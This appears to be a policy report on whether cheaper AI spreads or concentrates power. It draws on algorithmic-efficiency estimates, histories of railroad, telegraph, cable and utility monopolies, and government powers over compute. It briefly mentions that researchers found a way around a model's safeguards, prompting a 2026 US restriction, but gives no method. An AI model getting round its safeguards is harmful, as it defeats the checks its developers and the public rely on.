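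The highest estimate comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of several capability levels fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold.

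| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute | 3× | 1.5–64× | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training compute | 6× | 2–50× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | All training compute | 10× | 2–50× | 2 years |
| MIRI | Training compute, catch-up only | 20× | 2–200× | 1.5 years |

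The ranges overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong. The economist Parker Whitfill argues, according to Epoch AI, that growth could be up to nine times slower than one of these studies suggests, because the study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods. MIRI's figures for individual capability levels run from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic called this spread a sign of an unreliable method and blamed two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic conceded the point about the two models and agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. His own forecast for the following year implied a gain of about 13-fold.

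Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's catch-up rate describes how quickly others can reproduce something that already exists. Followers know it is possible and can train on the leader's outputs, while developers at the frontier have neither advantage. If followers gained 20-fold a year and the leader threefold, the smaller developer would pass the threshold in a year and a half, and the leader's advantage would shrink from 100-fold to about fivefold. Faster catch-up is the main way efficiency could narrow the gap between developers as well as spread access, though it should slow as the follower gets close, since there is less left to copy.

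Prices for using AI have fallen quickly too. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, whose hosts can't charge much above cost, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining price drop was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the same estimate as 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

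But the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the best models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Customers pay much less only if they are happy with last year's quality. A small organisation could therefore have better AI every year and still fall further behind a rich one.

### How far open models trail

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a more direct measure of access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* for June 2026 reports that the lag has been about four months since January, slightly longer than in October 2025. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

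Efficiency gains alone are unlikely to explain why open developers are only four months behind the leaders. At a 20-fold gain per year, four months of progress makes up for only a 2.7-fold disadvantage in compute. A developer that trained with a tenth of the leader's compute would need gains of 1,000-fold a year to be just four months behind. Open developers must therefore be using more than a tenth of the leaders' compute, learning from the leaders' models, or doing better on tests than in real use. All three are probably true to some extent.

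For anyone who only wants to use AI, the 4.2 years in the example greatly overstates the wait, because they don't have to train a model themselves if someone else releases one within months. But the release doesn't increase the number of copies they can afford to run.

### Gains that small developers miss

The leaders may keep their best methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Suppose the leader's efficiency improves threefold a year, but only part of this reaches a smaller developer, whose efficiency improves 1.7-fold. The smaller developer would then take about 8.7 years to pass the threshold instead of 4.2, and by then the gap between the two would have grown from 100-fold to about 14,000-fold. Secrecy can greatly delay access, but it can't prevent it as long as some improvements still spread.

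So far, secret methods seem to have mattered less than compute at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Company-specific methods made much more difference to smaller models, where some developers got the same results with a sixtieth of the compute that others needed. This suggests that small developers with unusually good methods can do well with smaller models but can't reach the frontier without a lot of chips. The data end before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, so secret methods may matter more now.

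Some improvements also work better with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most helped only a little. The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's report of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A developer with 30 times its rival's compute would therefore have seen its lead grow from 30-fold to about 120-fold when both adopted the same published design.

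If most progress is like this, efficiency gains widen the gap even when nobody keeps them secret. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because the researchers ran their experiments at tiny scales and extrapolated as far as $10^{23}$ operations. They also ran no experiments on improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's author suspects explain most of the recent progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few models to check whether gains depend on scale.

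### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Efficiency could also hurt compute owners by leaving them with chips nobody needs. The usual reply is the Jevons effect, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If efficiency cuts the price of AI work by a factor of $k$ and customers respond by buying $k^{\eta}$ times as much, their total use of compute changes by a factor of

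$$k^{\eta - 1}$$

Compute use rises if $\eta$ is above 1. With $\eta = 1.5$, for example, a threefold efficiency gain leads customers to buy 5.2 times as much AI work, which takes 1.7 times as much compute.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) asserts that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which would put $\eta$ above 1, but offers no measurement. Epoch AI's rough estimate that demand for tokens grows tenfold a year doesn't establish $\eta$ either, because people also use more AI when models improve. The estimate does suggest that efficiency isn't leaving data centers idle. If algorithms cut the compute per token threefold a year while use grows tenfold, the compute needed still more than triples. That is close to the growth in supply, so efficiency might keep a shortage from worsening if customers stayed with models of the same quality, but they have moved to models that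 need more compute.

Strong demand protects owners' revenue and, when chips are scarce, lets them raise prices. It is less clear that strong demand concentrates the use of AI. If millions of small businesses account for most of the new demand, owners could get richer while AI labor became more evenly spread.

### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's releases at the start of 2025 looked like a victory for efficiency. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 weakened to comply with export rules, or about 2,000 chips running for two months. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release, and published the weights. According to *Photons = Tokens*, R1 cost roughly a tenth of the going rate to run. On 27 January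 2025, Nvidia lost nearly \$600 billion in market value as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips.

The training figure covers only the final run, not the experiments before it. DeepSeek's efficiency was also less exceptional than it seemed. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which specialised in small models, got about 60 times as much. Epoch AI thinks ordinary software progress could explain much of how DeepSeek caught up, especially if it also learned from other developers' models.

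Access did widen, because anyone could download a model close to the best in the world and competing hosts could offer it cheaply. But DeepSeek soon ran out of server capacity, and the largest companies kept building. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled in 2025. The hyperscalers' capital spending reached \$156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, four times its level when GPT-4 came out. Their share of the world's AI compute was higher at the end of 2025 than in early 2024.

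Developers of closed models could still charge far more. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft, lists a price of \$14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 and \$0.41 for a version of DeepSeek V3.2. Even if better service explains part of the price gap, it suggests that many customers didn't think a cheap model was good enough.

Nobody knows how much the hyperscalers would have spent if DeepSeek hadn't released R1, so what happened after the release can't prove that efficiency increased demand for chips. But it is good evidence against the view that one efficient open model would make large data centers unnecessary.

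### Which assumptions matter most

Efficiency gains should lower estimates of how long a few companies can keep a given capability to themselves. They are a much weaker reason to expect AI labor to be spread evenly, because the largest owners and users of compute get the same gains and are adding chips faster. The table shows how each assumption should change an estimate of power concentration.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
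|---|---|---|
| Power comes from passing a fixed threshold | Lowers it | Even a hundredfold disadvantage in compute probably lasts only a few years |
| AI stops getting more useful beyond some level | Lowers it | The leaders reach the ceiling and others catch up |
| Open developers stay within months of the frontier | Lowers it | Users don't have to train their own models |
| Power comes from having a larger share of AI labor | No change | A gain that everyone gets leaves shares the same |
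| The leaders' compute grows faster than everyone else's | Raises it | The gap widens even as more people pass each threshold |
| Small advantages decide contests | Raises it | The best model wins even when rivals are close behind |
| Leaders keep their best methods secret | Raises it | Followers take longer to reach each threshold |
| Most gains need large amounts of compute | Raises it | The same invention helps large developers more |
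| Cheaper AI increases total demand for compute | Raises it for owners' economic power | Chips stay scarce and rents stay high |

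## How earlier infrastructure monopolies gained and lost political power

Rail freight, telegrams and electricity became much cheaper as the technology improved, but a few companies still owned the networks, and some used that position to influence governments. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) likens today's AI companies to the North American railroads, which imposed four time zones on the continent in November 1883. That was a striking use of power, but it doesn't show that the railroads could decide what governments did.

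### The Southern Pacific in California

After the transcontinental line opened in 1869, the Central Pacific Railroad (the Southern Pacific from 1882) controlled nearly all transport into, out of and within California. Shippers had no alternative, so the company could charge each of them as much as they could bear. If a crop cost \$70 to grow and sold for \$100 in the East, the railroad could charge almost \$30 to carry it, even if the haul cost \$10. If the price in the East rose to \$120, it could charge almost \$50. Gendzel finds in *The People versus the Octopus* that the company's rates did follow the market price of the goods rather than the cost of moving them.

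The railroad could also refuse service. It made towns pay subsidies for a connection. In 1872 its co-owner Charles Crocker told the Los Angeles city council that if the city didn't pay, "I will make the grass grow in the streets of your city."

California adopted a new constitution in 1879, partly to regulate and tax the railroad. Gendzel thinks this pushed the company into politics, and describes many bribes to legislators, judges and newspaper editors. The bribery probably began earlier. Letters released by the widow of David Colton, a partner in the railroad who died in 1878, show another partner, Collis Huntington, urging him to bribe state legislatures. Pacific Standard's *The Corrections* adds that the railroad came to dominate the commission that the new constitution created to control it. The railroad's dominance of the commission is the best evidence that it changed a political outcome.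 Much of the rest is inference from decades of favourable policy, which may partly reflect how much the state's economy needed the railroad.

The historian William Deverell doubts that the Southern Pacific was so powerful. Kornweibel (1995) lists some of the evidence in a review of Deverell's book *Railroad Crossing*. The company wanted federal money for a deep-water harbor at Santa Monica but lost to the supporters of San Pedro. Newspapers criticised it almost from the start, and by 1910 some of its own executives could support rate regulation. Deverell and Gendzel could both be largely right if the railroad usually won inside a small commission but often lost when another organised interest opposed it in public.

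The railroad's political dominance ended when Hiram Johnson, a prosecutor who promised to "kick the railroad out of politics", won the governorship in 1910. In 1911, the year he took office, the legislature passed a strong law to regulate the railroad. That October, voters gave themselves the power to pass and repeal laws and to dismiss officials. These powers didn't always serve the reformers. The first successful recalls of state officials removed two progressive legislators, and Gendzel concludes that wealthy interests later became skilled at using direct democracy themselves.

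### Western Union and the election of 1876

Western Union had a near-monopoly of American telegraph lines in the 1870s, and its close partner, the Associated Press, supplied newspapers with their national news. In *The Master Switch*, the law professor Tim Wu claims the two companies put Rutherford B. Hayes in the White House. In New America's (2010) summary of his argument, the Associated Press praised Hayes and attacked his Democratic opponent, Samuel Tilden. When Hayes seemed to have lost, Western Union let the *New York Times*, then a Republican paper, see telegrams from Tilden's side, which revealed that the Democrats were unsure they had won the South. Republicans then wired their allies there to contest the count. Western Union had promised to keep all messages "strictly private and confidential" (Wu, quoted in Ming, *Notes from The Master Switch*).

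Other accounts don't involve a leak. In The Reconstruction Era's *Counting the Vote in 1876*, John Reid, an editor at the *Times*, goes to a Republican official and demands that the party refuse to concede. He then takes the telegrams to Western Union's office and sends them on his newspaper's account, so the company's only role is to carry paid messages.

Western Union had the means to spy on Tilden. In December 1876 a House committee demanded all the messages that certain people had sent and received over several months, and the company's president, in a reply printed as *The President of the Western Union Telegraph Company*, did not deny having them. Private telegrams leaked from the company's files a few years later. According to American Heritage, they showed that Democrats had also tried to bribe the boards that certified the votes. But this doesn't prove that the company passed on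 any telegrams in November 1876.

Wu's claim is even harder to test because the election was so close. Hayes won by a single electoral vote, and his official margin in Florida was 45 votes after the state's board had thrown out some counties, so almost anything could have tipped the result. Historians generally accept that there were honest doubts about who had won several states, according to another article in American Heritage. They disagree about how the dispute ended. New America follows the usual story, in which Democrats accepted Hayes in return for the withdrawal of federal troops from the South. The Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *Stubborn myth of corrupt deal regarding Hayes persists 150 years later* (2026) argues that no bargain was needed by then, though the library has some interest in Hayes's reputation. The Associated Press's slanted coverage plausibly influenced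 the election, but Western Union's decisive leak remains unproven.

Western Union lost its dominance mainly because of business rivals and a new technology. It turned down the Bell telephone patents for \$100,000 and later offered 250 times as much for them, but was refused. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, attribute its decline to patent litigation and an attack by the financier Jay Gould. They point out that one closed system replaced another, since the Bell companies were no more supportive of open access.

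### Britain's submarine cables

British companies owned most of the world's submarine telegraph cables in the late nineteenth century, and their government made use of this. In the late 1890s, the government stopped a cable between Germany and the United States from crossing British soil, according to Al Majalla's *Information Warfare Is Here To Stay*. In 1902, Britain completed a cable route around the world that landed only on British imperial territory.

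Early on 5 August 1914, hours after Britain entered the war, a British ship dredged up Germany's cables and cut them. BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* identifies the ship as the Alert, but a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense identifies it as the Telconia. Most of Germany's overseas messages then had to travel on lines that Britain could read. Censors sat in the cable companies' offices from Cornwall to Hong Kong. The 180 censors in Britain handled 50,000 messages a day. Over the whole war, censors handled 80 million.

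According to the historian Richard Dunley, this reduced the share of news in American newspapers that came from Germany. In the weeks before the war, about a third of their stories about the crisis came from Germany. In the following year, 70% of front-page war stories came from Allied sources, and the share that came directly from Germany never exceeded 4%. Britain also used intercepted messages to build a record of world trade, which helped it seize suspect cargoes and blacklist firms that dealt with the enemy.

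The cables' effect on other governments' decisions is harder to show. Dunley notes that Americans knew about the censorship and remained sceptical. The strongest evidence is the Zimmermann Telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico American territory. Britain intercepted it, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war. But Germany had also just resumed submarine attacks on neutral shipping, so the telegram was probably not decisive by itself.

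Private companies owned these cables, but the British state got most of the power. Ownership also did not protect a company from other governments. When the United States fought Spain in 1898, it cut several cables that belonged to British and French companies, as War on the Rocks' *Silencing the Enemy* recounts, and Britain accepted this because it wanted the right to do the same.

Radio ended Britain's advantage. Germany turned to wireless telegraphy after losing its cables, although in 1917 wireless could still carry only a small part of transatlantic traffic (War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*). Shortwave radio was much cheaper, and in the late 1920s it took so much business that Britain and its dominions arranged for the cable companies to merge with Marconi's wireless business. They did this partly to save cables they might need in another war, so the state's dependence on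 the cables helped their owners survive a better technology.

### Samuel Insull and the electricity holding companies

Samuel Insull, who built Chicago's electricity system, controlled utilities in many states through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. A chain of them lets a small investment control a great deal of property. If a fraction $f$ of a company's capital is enough to control it, then each dollar at the top of a chain of $n$ companies controls

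$$\frac{1}{f^{\,n}}$$

dollars of assets at the bottom. Suppose half of each company's capital is voting stock and the rest is bonds and non-voting shares. Half of the voting stock, or a quarter of the capital, gives control. With three companies in the chain, one dollar controls \$64 of power plants and wires. Some chains had ten layers. By 1932 Insull's group and two others controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society. State regulators could set the prices of a local power company but had little authority over an owner in another state.

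Insull's best-documented attempt to influence politics failed. In 1926 he gave \$125,000 to Frank Smith, who was running for the Senate while he chaired the Illinois commission that regulated utilities. The money may have helped Smith win the Republican primary, and he went on to win the election by more than 60,000 votes. The U.S. Senate's *The Election Case of Frank L. Smith of Illinois (1928)* reports that senators investigated the donations, refused to let Smith take his seat, and in January 1928 voted 61 to 23 that he wasn't entitled to it.

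It is less clear whether Insull bought favours from the commission. TIME reported that he also gave smaller sums to the faction behind Smith's opponent, as part of a campaign against American membership of the World Court. According to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation that is sympathetic to Insull, Smith approved rate cuts totalling \$42 million. Falling costs could explain those cuts, so they don't prove that Smith was independent. The historian Forrest McDonald (2012), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, calls Insull a favourite scapegoat. Insull had argued that electricity was a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply a city more cheaply than several, and that the state should therefore regulate it. He may have been sincere, but state regulation also protected him from competitors.

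The holding companies won a concession in 1935, when President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to abolish the largest of them under a clause that opponents called the "death sentence". The New Republic's *Washington Notes* estimated that the companies spent between \$1 million and \$10 million fighting it and reported that they had more than a hundred lobbyists. The manager of the telegraph office in Warren, Pennsylvania, told senators that a utility's representative had written protests to the local congressman and signed them with 1,300 names from the city directory (*Bogus Telegrams*, 1935). Senator Hugo Black, who led the U.S. Senate investigation, became famous for exposing such methods. But Roosevelt had to accept a weaker clause to get the law passed, according to HistoryNet, so the lobbying probably changed the final text.

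By then the industry was in a bad position to resist. Fifty-three holding companies had gone into receivership or bankruptcy after the crash of 1929, and Insull's utility group had collapsed in 1932. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935 gave federal regulators power over the surviving companies, which the regulators spent well over a decade simplifying and breaking up. The Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding* (2006) recounts how Congress loosened the Act in 1978 and 1992 and repealed it in 2005.

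### Why Britain's railways had less power

Famous monopolies are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that corrupted governments. Britain's railway companies, by contrast, rarely got their way in Parliament after about 1870, even though they were as important to the economy as California's and many districts had only one.

Casson argues in *Public Service or Private Profit?* that the pursuit of profit drove the railways before 1870, and that from then until 1914 political demands for public service drove them, with profit only a constraint. The Spectator reported in March 1873 that members of all parties had denounced the railway companies in the House of Commons, and it hoped to be rid of the "Railway Interest" within five years. An Act of 1894 made it difficult for railways to raise their rates, and Tarran describes companies still struggling with those rigid rules in the years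 before the First World War.

The railways had not always been so weak. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage (2021), in *Private Benefits, Public Vices*, estimate that vote trading between members of Parliament accounts for nearly a quarter of the railway bills approved in the 1840s. Political influence was therefore greatest while Parliament was deciding who could build. It shrank once the lines were in place, because the companies couldn't move their track, needed a new Act for each extension, and served landowners and merchants in every constituency. Data centers are now being built, so the weakness of mature railways may be a poor guide to how much power data center owners will have in the next few years.

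### Five remedies

A common carrier has to serve everyone on reasonable terms without favouring some customers over others. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 imposed such duties on American railroads. Poole and Rosenthal's *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* analyses the long struggle in Congress that preceded the Act. Applied to compute, this rule would stop a cloud company from dropping lawful customers because it disliked them or competed with them. The rule works less well in a shortage, because somebody still has to decide which customers wait.

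Rate regulation sets the price as well. A regulator usually allows a company enough revenue to cover its running costs $O$, the yearly loss in value of its assets, and a fair return $r$ on what it has invested. For new assets that cost $A$ and last $L$ years, this is

$$R = O + \frac{A}{L} + rA$$

A regulated company with \$1 billion of assets and an 8% return would earn \$80 million a year. If the assets were railroad track that lasts 50 years, they would lose only \$20 million of value a year, so the company and its regulator would argue mainly about the return. Chips that last five years would lose \$200 million a year, and the main dispute would be over how long they last. If the company persuaded the regulator that the chips last only three years, it could collect another \$133 million a year.

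Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a narrower rule in American antitrust law, a court may order a monopolist to share something that competitors need and can't practically build themselves, if sharing is feasible. The idea goes back to 1912, when the Supreme Court made the railroads that controlled the crossings and terminals at St. Louis open them to rivals on equal terms. In 2004 the Court declined to say whether it recognised the doctrine. The doctrine would be hard to use against a hyperscaler, because no single company's data centers are essential while several others offer the same chips.

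Structural separation prohibits the owner of a network from competing with the businesses that rely on it. In 1906, for example, Congress barred railroads from hauling most goods they produced themselves. An equivalent rule for AI would make Google choose between renting out chips and developing Gemini. Separation removes the reason to favour an in-house product, so regulators don't have to detect each case of favouritism. But it can eliminate savings from running the two businesses together.

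Public ownership transfers a private owner's power over a network to the government. The British Post Office bought the country's inland telegraphs in 1870, and the state took over the railways in 1948, 75 years after members of Parliament called for it in the debate The Spectator described. Britain's use of the cables in 1914 shows how much a government can do with a network it controls.

A partial remedy can still be worth having. In the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, the Bell telephone company promised the US government that it would connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. Wu sees the agreement as official approval of a monopoly. Decherney and colleagues reply that the independents still had 45% of the market at the time and that Bell bought far fewer of them afterwards.

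### How long the remedies took

The dates in the table involve some judgment. Abuse counts as recognized when a legislature or official inquiry took it up. The exception is the cables, where the starting point is Britain's obstruction of the German line. A remedy counts as effective when it limited what the owner could do in practice.

| Infrastructure | Abuse recognized | Effective remedy | Years |
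|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Pacific | 1879, new state constitution | 1911, strong state regulation | 32 |
| Western Union | Early 1870s, proposals in Congress for a government telegraph | 1910, federal common-carrier duties | Nearly 40 |
| British cables | Late 1890s, German cable blocked | Late 1920s, shortwave radio | About 30 |
| Electricity holding companies | 1926, Senate hearings on Insull's donations | 1935, federal holding company law | 9 |
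| British railways | 1873, debate in the Commons | 1894, limits on rate increases | 21 |

The median time to an effective remedy in these five cases is about 30 years. Passing a law was often not enough. American railroads had federal duties from 1887, but the federal commission got a clear power to set maximum rates only in 1906. The fastest remedy followed an economic collapse that had ruined many of the companies concerned, and it would be unwise to count on another collapse. Britain's cloud inquiry reported its concerns in July 2025. If an effective remedy took as long as the fastest of the five, it would arrive in 2034.

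### How far the comparison holds for compute

Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, while track, cables and power plants can last for decades. In the 32 years it took California to bring the Southern Pacific under control, a compute owner would replace its chips about six times. The railroad could have stopped building in 1890 and still controlled the routes, but a compute owner has to keep spending enormous sums to stay ahead, and a rival can overtake it within one or two generations of chips. This weakens the worry that compute owners will have lasting dominance.

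Chips' short lifetimes also weaken legal remedies. If a court took nine years to order access to a cluster, the owner would already have scrapped the machines. A compute owner's land, buildings and, above all, grid connection last longer, so a regulator who wanted lasting influence over compute owners would do better to attach conditions to electricity than to particular chips.

Customers can rent compute in other countries, whereas a Californian farmer couldn't ship wheat on a railroad in Illinois. This makes any single owner less of a worry, at least when there is spare capacity. But it also lets owners serve customers from places with weaker rules, much as the holding companies escaped state regulators. Renting abroad also protects customers much less from Washington than from companies, because American export controls can reach chips in other countries.

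The railroad's victims were also easier to organise. Farmers and merchants across California knew who was overcharging them, and they could vote. A hyperscaler's most dependent customers are a few AI developers, and most people who use a chatbot don't know whose chips it runs on. That makes a popular revolt like that of 1910 less likely, although neighbours who object to a data center or blame it for their electricity bills could supply some of the votes for one.

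The greatest difference between AI and earlier infrastructure is that AI may supply labor. The Southern Pacific needed lawyers, lobbyists and train crews, any of whom could strike, leak or testify. The utilities' fake telegrams came to light because a telegraph manager told the Senate about them. An AI system could write 1,300 different letters without involving anyone who might later talk. Britain needed 180 censors to read 50,000 telegrams a day. At the speeds estimated earlier for Kimi K3, a single Blackwell chip could write a 20-token verdict on all 50,000 in about an hour. If AI also came to do much of the economy's other work, owners and governments would lose one of their main reasons to keep other people's cooperation. The danger would then probably be greater than the historical cases suggest, because every one of these monopolies depended on people who could refuse to help.

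The long delays and the lobbying success of 1935 should raise estimates of how much political influence compute owners could gain before anyone stops them. Estimates of how long a private owner could keep that influence should be lower, because elections, bankruptcies or new technology eventually broke even the strongest of these companies, and chips age much faster than railroad track. The history of cables is a reason to shift some concern from companies to the governments that can direct them. The estimates should fall further if legislators impose enforceable duties on compute owners while the industry is still building. They should rise sharply if owners come to dominate their regulators, as the Southern Pacific did, or use AI to replace the people who could expose them.

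## Whether governments can command compute owners

California took 32 years to bring the Southern Pacific railroad under control, whereas in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models within hours. But the government gave that order to a developer rather than to the companies that owned the chips, so the episode is only indirect evidence of governments' power over compute owners.

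### The restriction on Fable 5

The two models were Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected customers. Days after Fable 5's release, the government learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the discovery to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious weakness or pull the model, while Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

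Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a Commerce Department letter received on 12 June required the company to deny Fable 5 and a second model to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models stayed available.

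Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No such letter had previously restricted access to a model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Commerce's order weak. One of the two provisions that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Using a model is also unlikely to count as an export. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if somebody "releases" the technology to them, and someone who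 uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that customers can distill a model from its answers, but under its own past guidance, potential access isn't a release.

Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew it a week later, so the courts had little time to test it.

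### How the restriction ended

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, three of its main compute suppliers, to develop a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures.

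It is hard to say whether Anthropic or the government gave way. Anthropic obeyed at once and accepted closer supervision. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. The government may also have had its own reason to lift the ban, because a long one could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

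The government may get more from the threat of such orders than from the orders themselves. Bove cites a report that Anthropic had earlier refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI accepted a similar request and released GPT-5.6 to only about twenty partners, whose names it had cleared with the government. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* reports that the limited release lasted twelve days, and that OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

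### What losing access would cost Britain

Britain asked for an exemption from the June order, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In August the Financial Times reported that ministers had ordered an urgent study of what Britain would lose if the United States blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access* relays that the study would cover economic damage and cybersecurity, and that officials expected to finish it within weeks.

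The study has produced no public estimate, but simple arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. If a country's annual output is $Y$ and losing the newest models lowers it by a share $s$ for $T$ days, the cost is

$$Y \times s \times \frac{T}{365}$$

Britain's annual output is about £3 trillion. If the loss lowered output by 0.1%, 18 days would cost about £150 million and a full year £3 billion. If businesses came to depend on AI so heavily that losing it lowered output by 2%, a year would cost £60 billion. The June restriction probably fell near the low end of this range, because customers could fall back on older models or on Anthropic's competitors. These figures leave out the harm from any cyberattack that a better model would have helped prevent.

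Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti. Anthropic couldn't cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too, so the order also harmed the United States. This protection looks temporary, because the government had approved lists of American users for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 by the end of June, and such lists exclude foreigners without anyone having to check nationality in real time.

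In September the White House reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's official tester, the AI Security Institute, until American officials had reviewed them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain negotiated a reversal in October. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, still warned that a country in Britain's position must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

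### Powers that reach data centers

The June order took no chips from Anthropic, which could still run its older models on the same machines. The order's legal theory is also hard to extend to data centers. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce had classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. That classification could also be used to challenge the November rule on renting compute to Chinese companies. Even if the courts uphold that rule, export law gives a president no obvious way to cut off an American company that serves only Americans, because it covers foreign users and destinations.

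American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and they led Microsoft and Amazon to act against Amsterdam Trade Bank. But sanctions too require a foreign target or a foreign interest in the transaction.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 probably gives the US government its broadest power over domestic compute. It lets the president make a company accept contracts needed for national defense and complete them before its other work. The law covers services and facilities as well as goods, so a president could plausibly order a cloud company to give military work priority on its chips. It also protects a company from damages when obeying makes it break another contract, so a developer that lost its rented compute this way might be unable to recover its losses from the owner. The law's main powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

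President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports on very large computing clusters and training runs, but nobody is publicly known to have used it to take compute from a private customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the company was still fighting that decision in court in June.

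Taking over a data center would be harder to justify legally. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the owners obeyed and sued. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because Congress had given him no such power. A court might rule as quickly today, but even two months without chips would be a long delay for an AI developer.

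The government has more limited control over compute owners through their electricity supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue orders during a power emergency. The Energy Department used this authority during a winter storm in January 2026 to let the Texas grid operator direct data centers to run their backup generators. Such an order can change how a data center gets its power for a few days, but not whose computing work it runs.

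The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over models than over data centers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to restrict or recall one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to keep a model out of Europe, but not to make an American company keep providing one.

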